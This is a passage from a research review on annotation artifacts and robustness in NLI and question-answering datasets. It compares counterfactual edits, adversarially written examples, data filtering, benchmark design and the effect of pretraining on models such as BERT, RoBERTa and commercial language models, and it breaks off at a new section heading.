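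The studies also measure robustness differently. Khashabi and colleagues tested small changes to BoolQ questions, which resemble the edits in their training data. Huang and colleagues used text from other sources and changes made by programs. Training on edited examples has the clearest advantage on tests made of similar edits, such as Kaushik and colleagues' revised premises.

How much edited examples help also depends on the task. In film reviews, edits like replacing "great" with "dull" cover much of what a model needs to know. The relation between two sentences can change in far more ways, and a few thousand edits may cover only some of them.

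All these budgets were small. Khashabi and colleagues' main comparisons used budgets of 1,000 to 3,700, and Huang and colleagues used 8,300 pairs, about 1.5% of SNLI's training set. Neither study shows what would happen if workers wrote half a million edits, or if researchers added a few thousand edits to all of SNLI.

### Why narrow edits can do harm

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes the mixed results to the narrow range of changes that workers make. Take the premise "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the training data contains only the first kind of edit, a model learns that the verb matters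 and may learn to ignore the number.

The arithmetic is simple. Let the two possible labels be +1 and −1, and let *u* be the value of some feature that the edit leaves alone. If the seed has label *y*, the edited version has label −*y*. Together they add the following to the correlation between the feature and the label:

u × y + u × (−y) = 0

If *u* records an irrelevant word, researchers want the sum to be zero. But the sum is also zero if *u* records something relevant, such as the number of children. In Joshi and He's simplified linear model, every unedited feature gets a weight of zero, even if it is relevant. They prove that the model can do worse than one trained without edits if the edited features carry too little of the relevant evidence.

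To see whether this happens with real sentences, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on several types. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs:

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
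| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word replacements or on insertions improved accuracy on that type of edit but lowered it on most others. Insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points, far more than the variation between runs. Training on phrase replacements, which cover a wider range of changes, lowered accuracy on other types much less.

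Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs and found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they included more types of edit. But collecting more edits did not add enough variety. Edits beat ordinary SNLI pairs on MultiNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, and ordinary pairs did better after that. With BoolQ, adding more edits lowered the results on MultiRC. If this trend continues, editing on the scale of SNLI would be a poor use of money, unless the instructions produced much more varied changes.

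The benefit also depends on the model's pretraining. On MultiNLI, BERT scored about the same after training on edits (60.2%) as after ordinary training (59.7%). RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored lower with edits (70.0%) than without (73.8%). This fits Bandel and colleagues' finding that stronger models learn more from MultiNLI's few counterexamples.

Edits can even strengthen the old artifacts. Workers again used "no" and "not" to create contradictions, and a larger share of the hypotheses with a negation were contradictions in the edited set than in the seeds. When Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on MultiNLI pairs that had a negation but were not contradictions, it scored 55.7% after training on edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. This probably explains Huang and colleagues' result on "and false is not true". Shared words were also more strongly linked to entailment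 in the edited set than in the seeds, because a small edit often leaves the two sentences with most of their words in common.

### How often should an edit change the label?

Gardner and colleagues had modelled writers' habits as the rejection of certain ideas. They used the same approach to work out when edits would remove a bias, and concluded that edits should change the label about half the time.

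A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a word survives the edit, that a share *p* of the seeds with this word have label 1, and that an edit changes the label with probability *s*. An edited example has label 1 if its seed did and the label stayed the same, or if its seed had label 0 and the label changed. The share of edited examples with label 1 is therefore:

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Suppose 60% of the seeds with the word "outdoors" have label 1. If edits never change the label, the share stays at 60% in the edited examples. If they always change it, the share becomes 40%, which is an equally strong clue in the opposite direction. If they change it half the time, the share is 50%, whatever it was in the seeds.

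This condition applies to the edited examples on their own. If the seeds stay in the training set and each has one edit that changes its label, the two shares also average (60 + 40) / 2 = 50%. That is why Kaushik and colleagues' edits could reduce the clues in unchanged hypotheses even though every edit changed the label.

Neither method balances words that workers add for a particular purpose. If workers insert "not" mainly to make contradictions, then whether the label changes depends on which word they edit. Gardner and colleagues assume in their proof that it doesn't, but they acknowledge that human edits won't meet this assumption. They therefore offer the result as a guideline, advising researchers to aim to change the label about half the time and to keep checking the new data for biased words.

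They compared two of the expert-written contrast sets. For a typical word in BoolQ, the edits changed the answer about 43% of the time. Many words in the original questions occurred too often with "yes", but almost none in the edited questions showed a clear bias. The edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. This fits the theory, but two datasets on different tasks are weak evidence for it.

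### Training on a seed and its edits together

Part of the problem could be how models learn from edits. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits but changed the training method. Ordinary training shuffles all the examples, so a model may see a seed and its edits at very different times. PairCFR processes a seed and its edits together. It also trains the model to give similar internal representations to examples with the same label and different ones to examples with different labels. The model must distinguish each example from many unrelated ones as well as from its own edits, so it can't rely only on the edited words.

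These are average accuracies on MultiNLI and three of its stress tests:

| | Ordinary SNLI | Ordinary SNLI, similar reward | Edits, ordinary training | Edits, PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| RoBERTa | 64.7% | 65.9% | 63.8% | 66.8% |

With ordinary training, the edits again made little difference overall. With the edits, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 64.8% on the stress test for shared words, but fell from 52.5% to 45.8% on the one for negation.

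PairCFR improved both models. But using a similar reward with ordinary SNLI data produced more than half of RoBERTa's gain, so the edits themselves added less than one point.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model called T5 on 8,300 seeds and edits, and separately on 20,000 ordinary pairs. It scored 64.5% overall with the smaller, edited set and 61.2% with the ordinary one. Nearly all of this difference came from the stress test for shared words, where the scores were 67.1% and 52.9%. On MultiNLI's two test sections, training on the edited set raised scores by 1.5 and 0.2 points compared with the ordinary set.

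### Edits written by language models

Language models could make editing much cheaper, which would favour it under Khashabi and colleagues' formula. Older programs were little help with this. Khashabi and colleagues tried one that rephrased questions, and it turned the question about a fourth season into "Is there gonna be a season four of da vinci demons?" This has the same answer as the original question, and its wording is hardly more informative.

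Newer models can reverse an example's label with larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, producing versions that were more varied but still resembled the originals. In some settings, training on these versions improved a classifier more than training on human edits did. This fits the evidence that minimal edits provide too little variety.

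Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, applied machine editing to SNLI on a larger scale. The method has three steps:

1. A program finds pairs of words that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is" for contradiction.
2. GPT-5 mini takes examples with these words and rewrites the premise so that the label changes. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for instance, it put two boys and their trampoline "inside". GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then check each result, and both must approve it.
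3. A small model already trained on all of SNLI continues training on 14,631 seeds and their edits, mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The ordinary pairs change on every pass through the data.

The model's consistency on new seeds and their edits rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. When the ordinary pairs were left out of the mixture, consistency was the same but accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 84.1%. A modest number of edits can therefore change how a model trained on half a million independent examples handles known artifacts.

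The test consisted of 468 seeds and their edits, enough to rule out chance. But the language models that wrote and checked the training edits also wrote and checked the test edits, using the same instructions and many of the same artifacts. The checkers were also told to treat anything the premise doesn't mention as absent from the scene. SNLI has no such rule, so some of the improvement may come from learning the checkers' standard. The study included no text from other sources and did not compare the edits with the same amount of additional ordinary training.

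Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found smaller benefits in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026). They had three language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, edit examples from XNLI, a version of MultiNLI in 15 languages. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on the originals and the edits. Its accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points in English but fell in most cases in Swahili. The comparison favoured the edits, because the model trained without them had fewer examples.

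Many of the edits were faulty. They were meant to change BERT's prediction, but only 43% to 51% of the English ones did. The language models sometimes returned the text unchanged, or inserted "not" without producing the intended label. Wang and colleagues concluded that the edits did not reliably improve accuracy or robustness.

Filtering can remove some of these errors. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes an earlier system, DISCO, in which a large language model writes the edits, a second model trained for the task filters them, and a smaller model learns from those that remain. Most work on machine-written edits also uses a large model to improve a small one. According to *COFFEQA*, few researchers have studied edits as training data for large language models themselves.

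## Have other ways of collecting or filtering examples worked better?

Some other methods have produced harder tests, and a few have produced better training data, but none has clearly replaced the method behind SNLI and SQuAD. Besides editing examples, researchers have asked people to write examples that a current model gets wrong, changed the writing task, and filtered or regenerated the data afterwards.

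### Questions without answers

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to create SQuAD 2.0, so that models could no longer treat every question as answerable. Workers saw a paragraph with its existing questions and wrote up to five similar ones that the paragraph did not answer. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

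The best of three models scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where humans scored 89.5 and a program that declined every question would score 48.9. Unanswerable questions generated by two programs were much easier for models to recognise than those written by people.

Workers wrote these questions to target a known shortcut, without interacting with a model. At first the questions were hard even for models that had trained on similar ones, which was not true of Jia and Liang's distractors. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) noted that the best systems had long since passed the human score.

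### Writing examples against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked workers to write examples that would fool a model. Each worker saw a short passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the hypotheses that fooled the model. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process.

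| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | Several copies of RoBERTa | Several copies of RoBERTa, with more training data |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Attempts that fooled the model and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy after training on SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy with all three rounds added | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

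The last row also includes training on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The training sets include attempts that failed to fool the model, while the test sets contain only attempts confirmed to have fooled it.

Training on all three rounds helped less on other tests. RoBERTa's accuracy stayed at 92.6% on SNLI and rose from 90.8% to 91.0% on MultiNLI. On the stress tests, Nie and colleagues found that adding the new data raised its accuracy from 62% to 81% on numbers and from 82% to 86% on opposites, but hardly changed it on negation or shared words. The gain on numbers fits what the workers wrote, since over 30% of the examples in the first two rounds involve reasoning about quantities.

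The new examples had artifacts of their own. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, about two points below the model given both sentences. A hypothesis-only model that wasn't trained on the new data did no better than guessing, so at least some of the clues differed from those in SNLI. Nie and colleagues concluded that the tests were too hard for the best models to gain much from the premise.

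Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied the same idea to SQuAD. Their dataset, often called AdversarialQA, has 12,000 questions written against each of three models (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa). A worker beat the model if its answer had an F1 score of 40 or less when compared with the worker's own answer. Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time and RoBERTa 44% of the time.

Bartolo and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind. These are its F1 scores:

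| Training questions | SQuAD | Questions written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, were the best training data on the last two datasets and nearly the best on questions written against RoBERTa. Trying to beat stronger models seems to have led workers to write less typical questions. Combining the adversarial questions with all of SQuAD's training data removed the loss on SQuAD. The gain on DROP is less impressive because DROP's creators also used BiDAF to reject easy questions.

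### Does adversarial writing help elsewhere?

The best evidence comes from *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), which randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that would fool BERT, another did the same with a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three worked from the same Wikipedia passages for the same basic pay, but workers facing a model earned an extra $0.15 for each question that fooled it.

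From the BERT group's questions, the researchers built one training set of those that had fooled BERT and another of randomly chosen ones, successful or not. They matched both with ordinary questions, taking the same number from each passage. Each set had about 11,300 questions. RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on them were:

| Tested on | Ordinary questions | Adversarial, chosen at random | Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT |
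|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 23.4 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| DROP | 38.9 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| Natural Questions | 61.7 | 62.6 | 56.6 |
| SQuAD | 82.2 | 81.4 | 77.6 |
| NewsQA | 61.9 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| SearchQA | 33.0 | 23.6 | 21.5 |

Adversarial training helped on adversarial tests, including DROP, and usually hurt elsewhere. This is compatible with the more optimistic results of Bartolo and colleagues, whose only outside tests were DROP and Natural Questions, the two outside datasets in the table on which training on the random adversarial questions also worked well.

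Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT made the results worse on every outside dataset in the table. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers learned to avoid asking for them. Of 1,130 ordinary questions set aside for development, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Training on the last set therefore gives a model few examples of a very common kind of question. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to each set narrowed the gaps on NewsQA, TriviaQA and SearchQA but did not close them.

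The evidence for NLI is more limited. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same number of adversarial examples, accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by half a point or less. Bowman and colleagues compared 8,500 examples from MultiNLI with 8,500 from the combined Adversarial NLI training set, and the MultiNLI examples gave slightly better results on other tasks. But the combined set also includes all of SNLI and MultiNLI, so only about 15% of the 8,500 examples drawn from it were adversarial.

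### One model's quirks

If people write examples against one model, they may find quirks of that model instead of general weaknesses. Bartolo and colleagues tested this by retraining each of their three models on the same data with new random seeds. By design, the original models got none of the questions written against them exactly right. The retrained BiDAF got 12% exactly right, BERT 19% and RoBERTa 16%, so only a modest share of the questions depended on the random seed of one training run.

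Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa in their later rounds to avoid this problem, but the examples still seem to reflect weaknesses that RoBERTa models share. After training on all the training data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on round 1, which workers wrote to fool BERT, but by less than one point on rounds 2 and 3, which they wrote to fool RoBERTa. The ranking of models on such a test therefore depends partly on which model the workers were trying to fool.

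### Changing the writing task

Other researchers kept models out of the process and changed the instructions. In their experiment, Bowman and colleagues tested two other new tasks besides the editing ones. In one, the premise was a whole paragraph. In the other, annotators saw two similar premises and wrote one sentence true only of the first and another false only of the first.

Like editing, both tasks weakened the link between particular words and labels but produced less useful training data than free writing. RoBERTa's average on SuperGLUE was 1.9 points lower with paragraphs and 3.0 points lower with paired premises than with free writing. With XLNet, the losses were at most 1.4 points. Free writing should have been at a slight disadvantage, because the annotators had received more feedback by the time they reached the later tasks.

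In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) collected examples without asking workers to write anything. A program paired similar sentences from news articles or Wikipedia, or paired an English Wikipedia sentence with a machine translation of a similar sentence in another language. Workers only labeled the pairs. The same budget bought about twice as many examples as it did when workers wrote them.

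The extra examples did not make up for their lower quality. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each set before training it on five SuperGLUE tasks. Compared with no NLI training, the written examples based on news raised its average score by 0.3 points, and those based on Wikipedia lowered it by 0.5. The automatically paired examples lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3 points. The results on NLI were less clear, because similar pairs from Wikipedia did about as well as written examples from the same source on average over nine tests.

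Automatic pairing also produced hypotheses with fewer telltale words such as "never", but made the number of shared words a much stronger clue to the label. In the automatically paired news examples, the two sentences shared 47% of their words on average if the label was entailment and 22% or 23% otherwise. For written news examples, the figures were 24% and 18%. Vania and colleagues concluded that having people write examples was still the best method known and that researchers should try to improve it.

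### Training the writers, and hiring more of them

Better-trained workers might write better examples for the same task. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested this with multiple-choice reading questions in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data*. They randomly assigned workers to four groups. One group only wrote questions, and another also had to explain what made their questions difficult. The other two took a tutorial and then did up to three rounds of practice. After each round, workers got feedback and only some were chosen to continue. Experts judged the practice work in one of these groups, and mostly other crowdworkers did so in the other.

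The researchers collected about 1,500 questions from each group and compared RoBERTa with people on those that all the checkers had answered the same way:

| Group | People | RoBERTa | Gap | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 | $1.75 |
| Writing and explaining | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 | $2.00 |
| Feedback from crowdworkers | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 | $5.00 |
| Feedback from experts | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 | $3.76 |

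On these unanimous questions, expert feedback doubled the gap between people and RoBERTa. On a larger sample that included disputed questions, the gap grew only from 8.7 to 12.2 points, partly because people also did worse (92.8% instead of 95.9%). A model that saw the passage and the answer choices but not the question scored lowest on the questions written with expert feedback, so these questions probably had fewer artifacts. Explanations didn't help, and many workers reused the same one or wrote trivial ones. Most of the added cost was for training, and trained and untrained workers' questions both cost $1.75 each, so the difference in price would shrink on a larger dataset.

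Nangia and colleagues measured how difficult the questions were as a test, but did not show that training a model on them would make it more robust. Selection also reduces the number of writers, since only about 20% of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round.

Geva and colleagues found that a model can more easily learn individual writers' habits when the group of writers is small. Nie and colleagues therefore had some workers write only test examples. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these workers' examples and 53.7% on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues called such differences negligible. But before training on the new data, RoBERTa had scored about 31% on both, so these workers' examples don't seem to have been harder. Some of the gain from training probably came from learning the habits of the writers in the training data. Hiring more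 writers would reduce this effect, but it wouldn't reduce the habits that most writers share.

### Filtering and regenerating data

Instead of collecting different examples, researchers can remove the easy ones. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, introduced a program called AFLite for this. It works in four steps:

1. A pretrained model converts each example into a list of numbers.
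2. The program trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the dataset and tests each on the remaining examples.
3. Each example gets a score, which is the share of these tests in which its label was predicted correctly. If 50 classifiers are tested on an example and 45 get it right, its score is 0.9.
4. The program removes the examples with the highest scores and starts again.

Filtering SNLI in this way lowered a strong model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. Models trained on filtered data also did better on several outside tests. The main objection is that a filter can't distinguish a pair that a model solves through an artifact from one that it solves using the meanings of the words, so it may remove useful examples along with the bad ones.

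*Dataset Cartography* (2020), by Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, sorts examples using the probability that a model gives to the correct label after each pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the model's *confidence* in the example, and their standard deviation is the *variability*. If the probabilities over four passes are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the confidence is 0.55 and the variability is about 0.30.

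Examples with low variability are easy to learn when confidence is high and hard to learn when it is low, and many of the hard ones have wrong labels. Examples with high variability, which the researchers call ambiguous, were the most useful for outside tests. Training on the most ambiguous third of a dataset often matched or beat training on the whole dataset in these tests. But a model trained on a very small set of only ambiguous examples could fail to learn the task, so some easy examples are necessary.

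Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used these maps to create new data in *WANLI*. They found ambiguous examples in MultiNLI and had GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, write new ones with similar patterns of reasoning. A program filtered the results, and crowdworkers labelled them and revised them where necessary. The dataset has about 108,000 examples, roughly a quarter as many as MultiNLI, but models trained on it did better than models trained on MultiNLI on all eight outside tests, including by 11 points on HANS and 9 on Adversarial NLI.

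WANLI's result is one of the strongest for any alternative to the original method. However, WANLI differs from MultiNLI in how the researchers chose the patterns, who wrote the sentences and who labelled them, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. Language models also have their own writing habits, as Proebsting and Poliak later found when they gave models SNLI's instructions.

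In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) proposed strengthening the biases in the training set instead of filtering them out, and testing models on examples where those biases give the wrong answer. They argued that filtering never removes every bias, and that a filtered training set can hide whether a model can overcome the biases that remain. For example, researchers could train a model mainly on pairs whose label a hypothesis-only classifier can guess, and test it on the others. Their splits were harder for models than the original ones, and harder even than hand-made challenge sets.

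Such a test is useful for comparing training methods, but it isn't meant to produce the best model for practical use. Its scores may be low partly because the examples that simple classifiers get wrong include more labelling errors.

### What makes a good benchmark?

Many of these methods produce tests that current models fail, but researchers disagree about whether that makes a good benchmark, a shared test for comparing models. Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria:

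- A higher score should mean that a model is better at the task in general.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large and hard enough to detect the differences that matter.
- It should not reward models for harmful social biases.

"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) criticizes SNLI and SQuAD as too repetitive and easy, but argues that collecting examples on which a model fails is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. The resulting test leaves out whatever that model already does well, even if it is an essential part of the task. It can also reward other models for being different from that model, even if they are no better.

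Suppose a test consists only of the 10% of questions that model A gets wrong. Model B also gets 10% of all questions wrong, but none of the same ones, so it scores 100% on this test. Model C gets only 5% of all questions wrong, but all of them are among A's mistakes, so it scores 50%. The test makes C look far worse than B, even though C makes half as many mistakes overall.

Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that harder tests have a statistical advantage. A few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, but detecting it takes about 100 times as many examples. Bowman and Dahl would rather make tests harder by combining the work of crowdworkers and experts, and by checking labels more thoroughly.

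The case for adversarial benchmarks starts from how quickly models master fixed ones. *Dynabench* (2021) points out that models used to need decades to reach human scores on a benchmark and now need only a few years. It introduced a website where people write examples to fool the best current models over repeated rounds, guided by the hypothesis that research will progress faster if the tests change along with the models. Nie and colleagues had similarly argued that if models master Adversarial NLI, researchers can always collect another round. They also thought that the challenge of fooling a model gave workers a better reason to write carefully.

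According to Dynabench's documentation, which Bowman and Dahl quote, fixed benchmarks contain artifacts and "researchers overfit on benchmarks". There is strong evidence of artifacts, although Adversarial NLI also contains them. The claim about overfitting is less well supported, at least for SQuAD, where Miller and colleagues found no sign that years of submissions had inflated the scores.

Later work on the platform addressed part of the criticism. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs the submitted models itself and measures their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy. People can also try the models directly. Bowman and Dahl accept occasional contests that compare how hard several systems are to fool, provided that researchers also use an ordinary test. Such a contest avoids the problem with models B and C, because people write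 questions aimed at each model's own mistakes.

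## Does the problem persist in large language models?

Newer models have nearly eliminated some of the failures that researchers found between 2017 and 2019. SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD have not changed, so the weakness of the earlier models must explain part of the problem. But the data mattered too, because changing the training examples can make the same model much more or less robust.

### What pretraining changed

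BERT and RoBERTa learned from a large amount of ordinary text before training on labelled examples. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared such models with older ones on seven datasets, training them on one kind of text and testing them on another. On a test of how similar two sentences are in meaning, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% on the new text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT trained for NLI on MultiNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on new pairs of that kind, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. This change of source was mild, because workers wrote all three kinds of pair under the same instructions.

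The amount of text doesn't fully explain the improvement. BERT learned from about 3 billion words and word pieces, while one set of word vectors used in the older models was trained on about 840 billion. Larger versions of BERT were no more robust than smaller ones, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, was more robust than BERT. The advantage may also depend on clean data, since *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) found that pretrained models were less robust than older ones when the data was noisy.

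Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found a more specific reason for progress on HANS, where shared words often suggest the wrong label. They trained each model on MultiNLI for up to 20 passes:

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
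| BERT, smaller version | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, larger version | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI's training data in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those whose premise and hypothesis shared the most words. When they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored hardly above 50% on HANS, the score for random guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower their scores.

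Pretraining had therefore made these models better at learning from the few training pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, without itself teaching them to avoid it. A few such pairs were not always enough. PAWS tests whether models can tell if two questions mean the same thing, with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The pretrained models scored only 36% to 43% on it, although their training data contained 247 similar counterexamples. The sentences in PAWS are longer and more complex than those in HANS, and the models learned them much more slowly even when trained on PAWS itself.

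### Old failures cited as current ones

Jia and Liang's 2017 study of distracting sentences tested models without this kind of pretraining, but later papers often cited it as evidence about neural networks in general. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warned that such citations made current systems look weaker than they were. For example, an award-winning 2020 paper used the 2017 results to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

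Bowman compared the best 2017 model with two newer ones. Gupta and colleagues later ran the same test on their 19 models. These are F1 scores on SQuAD, with the crowdworkers' scores from the 2017 study for comparison:

| | Ordinary SQuAD | One random distractor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 50 | 31 |
| BERT (2018) | 87 | 72 | 15 |
| XLNet (2019) | 89 | 77 | 12 |
| Best of Gupta and colleagues' models | 94 | 85 | 9 |
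| Crowdworkers | 93 | 89 | 3 |

The researchers may not all have scored the test the same way, but scoring differences can't explain so large a trend. The best models still lost more points than people did.

Bowman also randomly sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and half studied only BERT. Such delays can be hard to avoid, because careful analysis takes time, but they can seriously mislead readers. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a 2020 successor, scored 96%. Bowman also considers hype a real problem, but he argues that a company that sees a system work well will not trust researchers who have dismissed it, even when they warn about real harms.

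Progress on the NLI challenge sets was uneven. The best of Gupta and colleagues' models scored 97.9% on Glockner and colleagues' one-word changes, where ESIM had scored 65.6%. On HANS, the best score was 98.9% on the lexical overlap pairs but about 70% on the pairs for each of the other two heuristics. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model also remained inconsistent on contrast sets, except those for film reviews. Having it write out its reasoning before answering hardly helped.

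Better training data removed some of these weaknesses. After training on WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 and crowdworkers wrote together, an 11-billion-parameter T5 did about as well on every part of HANS as on WANLI's own test examples, though it got only 78.3% of those right.

### Training language models on SNLI

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, compared large language models with *encoders*, the family of smaller models that includes BERT and RoBERTa. They trained the encoders on all of SNLI. They gave three commercial language models only 10,000 SNLI pairs, less than 2% as many, and then tested everything on other NLI datasets:

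| Model | SNLI training pairs | SNLI | Six harder test sets | Five easier test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, larger version | about 550,000 | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa, larger version | about 550,000 | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

The SNLI scores are almost the same, but on the harder test sets the language models beat the best encoder by 11 to 17 points. The number of SNLI examples mattered much less than what the model had learned beforehand.

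The comparison is somewhat unfair to the encoders, because three of the six harder sets are the rounds of Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. On the other three, DeBERTa averages 52.9% and the language models average 59.4% to 65.7%, a still substantial advantage of 7 to 13 points. On WANLI, one of these three sets, DeBERTa did about as well as the language models.

Stacey and colleagues also tested two of the language models before training, with a few examples in the input:

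| | SNLI | Six harder test sets | Five easier test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini before SNLI training | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini after SNLI training | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash before SNLI training | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash after SNLI training | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Both models were already fairly good at NLI. Training on SNLI raised their SNLI scores by 7 to 10 points but lowered their scores on the harder sets by 5 to 11. This is some of the clearest evidence that the problem lies in the data itself. The models had apparently learned habits that suit SNLI and not much else, as Awadalla and colleagues' results had suggested for SQuAD.

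Replacing up to 15% of the 10,000 pairs recovered part of the loss. Stacey and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the harder sets by 1.5 points by using pairs that were difficult for it to classify. Gemini's average rose by 2.8 points with longer, more complex pairs that it had generated.

A small language model can still do well on SNLI and poorly on harder examples. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that did no better than guessing on SNLI before training. After training on SNLI, with each sentence converted into a graph of simple statements, it scored 89.7% on SNLI but only 28.5% to 33.0% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. Nearly all of its ability at the task came from SNLI, and it handled harder examples no better than the models of 2019 did.

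### When people disagree about the label

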